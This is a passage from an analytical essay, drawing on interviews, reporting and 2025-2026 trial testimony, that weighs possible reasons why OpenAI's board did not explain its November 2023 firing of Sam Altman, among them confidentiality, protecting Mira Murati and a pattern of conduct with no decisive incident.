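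Sidhu also asked why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. Toner replied that employees were told either Altman would return immediately with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She said that many also feared he would retaliate against them, and that managers at his first startup had twice asked its board to fire him. She didn't mention the board's silence, perhaps because she thought a fuller explanation would have made no difference or because she didn't want to reopen the subject.

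Sidhu sent Altman a transcript and got a reply from Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board. Taylor was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues". He repeated WilmerHale's finding that worries about safety or finances had not caused the firing, and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He did not dispute any of her examples. The WilmerHale finding does not really contradict her, because she did not claim that a product was unsafe; she complained that the directors couldn't believe what Altman told them, including about safety processes.

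### Why Toner still held back in 2025

A year later Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, asked Toner what limits there were on what she could say. Her answer, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, is the most direct explanation any of the four directors has given for staying quiet. She said that as a former director she still had confidentiality obligations that did not apply to former employees. She also said that lawyers in ongoing legal proceedings could compare her statements, so "minor discrepancies could cause problems". Some people, she added, had told her things in confidence or would be drawn into the story if she went into detail.

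Two of these reasons are legal, but neither is a fear of being sued by Altman. The worry about discrepancies is one a likely witness would have. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Toner later testified in that lawsuit, which Musk first filed in February 2024. The directors can't have had that case in mind in November 2023, but a careful lawyer could have warned them then that some lawsuit might follow.

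Toner also gave an example of her own silence that does date from 2023. Soon after the firing, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough known as Q*, and many people took this to be the real reason for Altman's removal. Toner told Labenz that the story was "totally false". The board knew about the research but never received such a letter. She had not said so earlier because she didn't want to discuss the work, which led to the reasoning models o1 and o3, before OpenAI announced it.

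Toner let a dramatic and false explanation stand for more than a year because correcting it would have touched on confidential research. That makes it easier to believe that she also took confidentiality seriously during the review period. But confidentiality does little to explain the board's silence on the call with executives, who ran the company and already had access to its secrets.

She also told Labenz that she was not holding back anything more shocking than what she had said on The TED AI Show. She described the rest as "almost like boring detail" that would take a lot of context to explain.

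### Protecting the executives who had talked

Some of that detail came from Mira Murati, and Keach Hagey's reporting suggests that the directors kept quiet partly to protect her. Hagey, one of the Wall Street Journal reporters who had described the executives' call, published a much fuller account in March 2025, taken from her book about Altman. In the passage that Reece (2025) quotes, the directors felt they "couldn't divulge" that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she was leading the revolt.

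The directors had grounds to think that Murati needed protection. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's article, when Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's memo to the directors had a section on this titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback".

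In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, so it would have been hard to use the memo without exposing her. He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the other directors] disappear".

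In one episode in the memo, Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, did not need to go through the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, had allegedly said no such thing. The executives were asking for this kind of example, a specific false statement about a safety procedure, with screenshots. But Kwon was on the executives' call, where he was one of the board's fiercest critics. If the directors had raised the episode, he could have confirmed or denied it immediately, and everyone would have asked how the board knew what Altman had said to Murati.

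Wanting to protect Murati would also fit Toner's later behavior. Six months after the firing, she still referred only to "two" executives, and in 2025 she talked about people who didn't need to be dragged in.

But Murati was not the source for everything. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. Toner had found out for herself that Altman claimed the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one, according to Zvi's summary. McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should leave the board. The directors could have given the executives these examples without exposing Murati, so protecting her can explain why they held back the memo but not why they gave no examples.

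It also can't explain why they were slow to talk to Murati herself, as Zvi objected. By his reading of Hagey, they hadn't told her the reasons for the firing even when they asked her to become interim chief executive. They told her later that weekend, probably too late to win her support.

The directors may also have doubted that Murati would back them up. In recorded testimony played at the trial in May 2026, she said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Asked whether she had found him candid by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's post that Futurism reproduced. Her answer largely supports what the board believed, but she gave it under oath in a 2025 deposition,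 after she had left OpenAI. In November 2023 she signed a letter demanding the directors' resignation, and she might well have disowned the evidence if they had named her as their source.

### A pattern with no decisive incident

On 21 November 2023, a person close to the board told Axios that no single incident had led to the firing. The directors later described it in much the same way under oath. In video testimony played at the trial, Toner said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman and that there had been "repeated crisis events", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had wanted to paint a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

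A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, gave a similar description independently of the trial. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. The reporters wrote that the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

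Toner said on The TED AI Show that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any individual incident, and that the directors lost trust in him because of years of such incidents. A case like this is difficult to put into a press release or defend on a hostile call, because anyone who hears about only one incident will tend to judge it alone and wonder why it was worth firing him over.

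Business Insider reported in the week of the firing that Sutskever had given employees two examples of Altman's conduct. He said Altman had given two people the same project and had told two directors different things about the same member of staff. Employees found the examples unconvincing, which is understandable, since managers often do both.

At least one of the examples may have been a bad summary of a more serious dispute. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey, Altman had promised each of them control of OpenAI's research, and the company lost months of work as a result. If this was the "same project" that Sutskever meant, the short version left out nearly everything that made the dispute serious. But the full version would have revealed that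 one of the four directors had a personal grievance against the man he had just fired.

The clearest example, Altman's alleged lie about McCauley, was also awkward to cite. Toner said that it happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing him, so it can't have prompted those talks. Sutskever also testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and had at one point expressed support for it. He thought that her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. If the board had led with this incident, Altman's allies could have portrayed the firing as revenge by a director he had tried to remove, and pointed out that Sutskever had once agreed with him.

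Later coverage suggests the directors were right to expect one example to crowd out the others. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, put Toner's line about learning of ChatGPT on Twitter in the headline. Two years later, Daily Journal headlined its report on her testimony *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Yet the ChatGPT launch is probably the weakest of her four examples, because OpenAI released it as a research preview and few people there expected it to become so popular.

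Still, the directors could have described several incidents together to show the pattern. Toner described four in a couple of minutes on the podcast. They were easy to follow, and at least two, the fund and the safety processes, do not sound trivial. The board had a 52-page memo and 40 minutes with the executives. The lack of a decisive incident explains why the directors might have been reluctant to rely on one example, but it is a poor excuse for giving none.

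The board's silence also encouraged people to suspect a hidden reason. Altman still suspected one in 2026, when he was asked at the trial about the board's charge that he had not been consistently candid. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he told the jury, according to Daily Journal. He had an interest in doubting it, and WilmerHale had found that the board's statement accurately gave its reasons. But the directors had refused to explain themselves to him as well, so they are partly responsible for his suspicion.

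### Inexperience and poor preparation

The directors may not have been ready to explain themselves. Sutskever said at his deposition that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced", and he repeated the criticism at the trial months later.

The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had done so. He had not spoken to Kwon himself about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had attributed to Brad Lightcap a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a startup investment firm Altman used to run, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. Asked why he hadn't talked to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

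Kwon and Lightcap were both senior executives at OpenAI that week, and both opposed the firing. The board had not asked either of them for his account, so it had good reason to fear giving details to a group of executives. The directors did not need a lawyer to see this risk, although a lawyer who knew how little they had verified would surely have pointed it out.

The directors' secrecy before the firing had made the problem worse. Because they told almost no one, they couldn't test their explanation on anybody who knew the company or find out how the staff would react. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and he denied Hagey's account that he had expected them to cheer. On either account, the directors had prepared for a much calmer weekend, and a two-sentence announcement might have been enough if employees hadn't felt strongly.

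According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that after the firing she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The directors, meanwhile, seem to have had no settled plan for who would run the company. Sutskever recalled that they spent part of that weekend discussing a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

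Sutskever's account deserves some skepticism. He made the remarks about inexperience in answer to OpenAI's own lawyer, and OpenAI stood to benefit if the jury saw the old board as amateurs. He also held a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But his admissions about what he had failed to check are more credible than his criticism of the board, because they reflect badly on him as well as on his colleagues.

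Inexperience also doesn't explain some of the facts well. D'Angelo ran his own company. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and the directors discussed it intensively for several weeks, so they had time to write a one-page explanation. Inexperienced people are as likely to say too much as too little, and Toner said too much when she made her remark about the company's destruction. Poor preparation explains the first day more convincingly than it explains the Sunday night memo to the staff.

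Sutskever's deposition and the reported testimony of Toner, McCauley and Murati don't settle which of these reasons mattered most. The lawyers in Musk's case wanted to know whether Altman had been honest and whether the nonprofit had kept control of the company, so their questions produced a lot of evidence about why the directors fired him but very little about why they wouldn't explain the firing.
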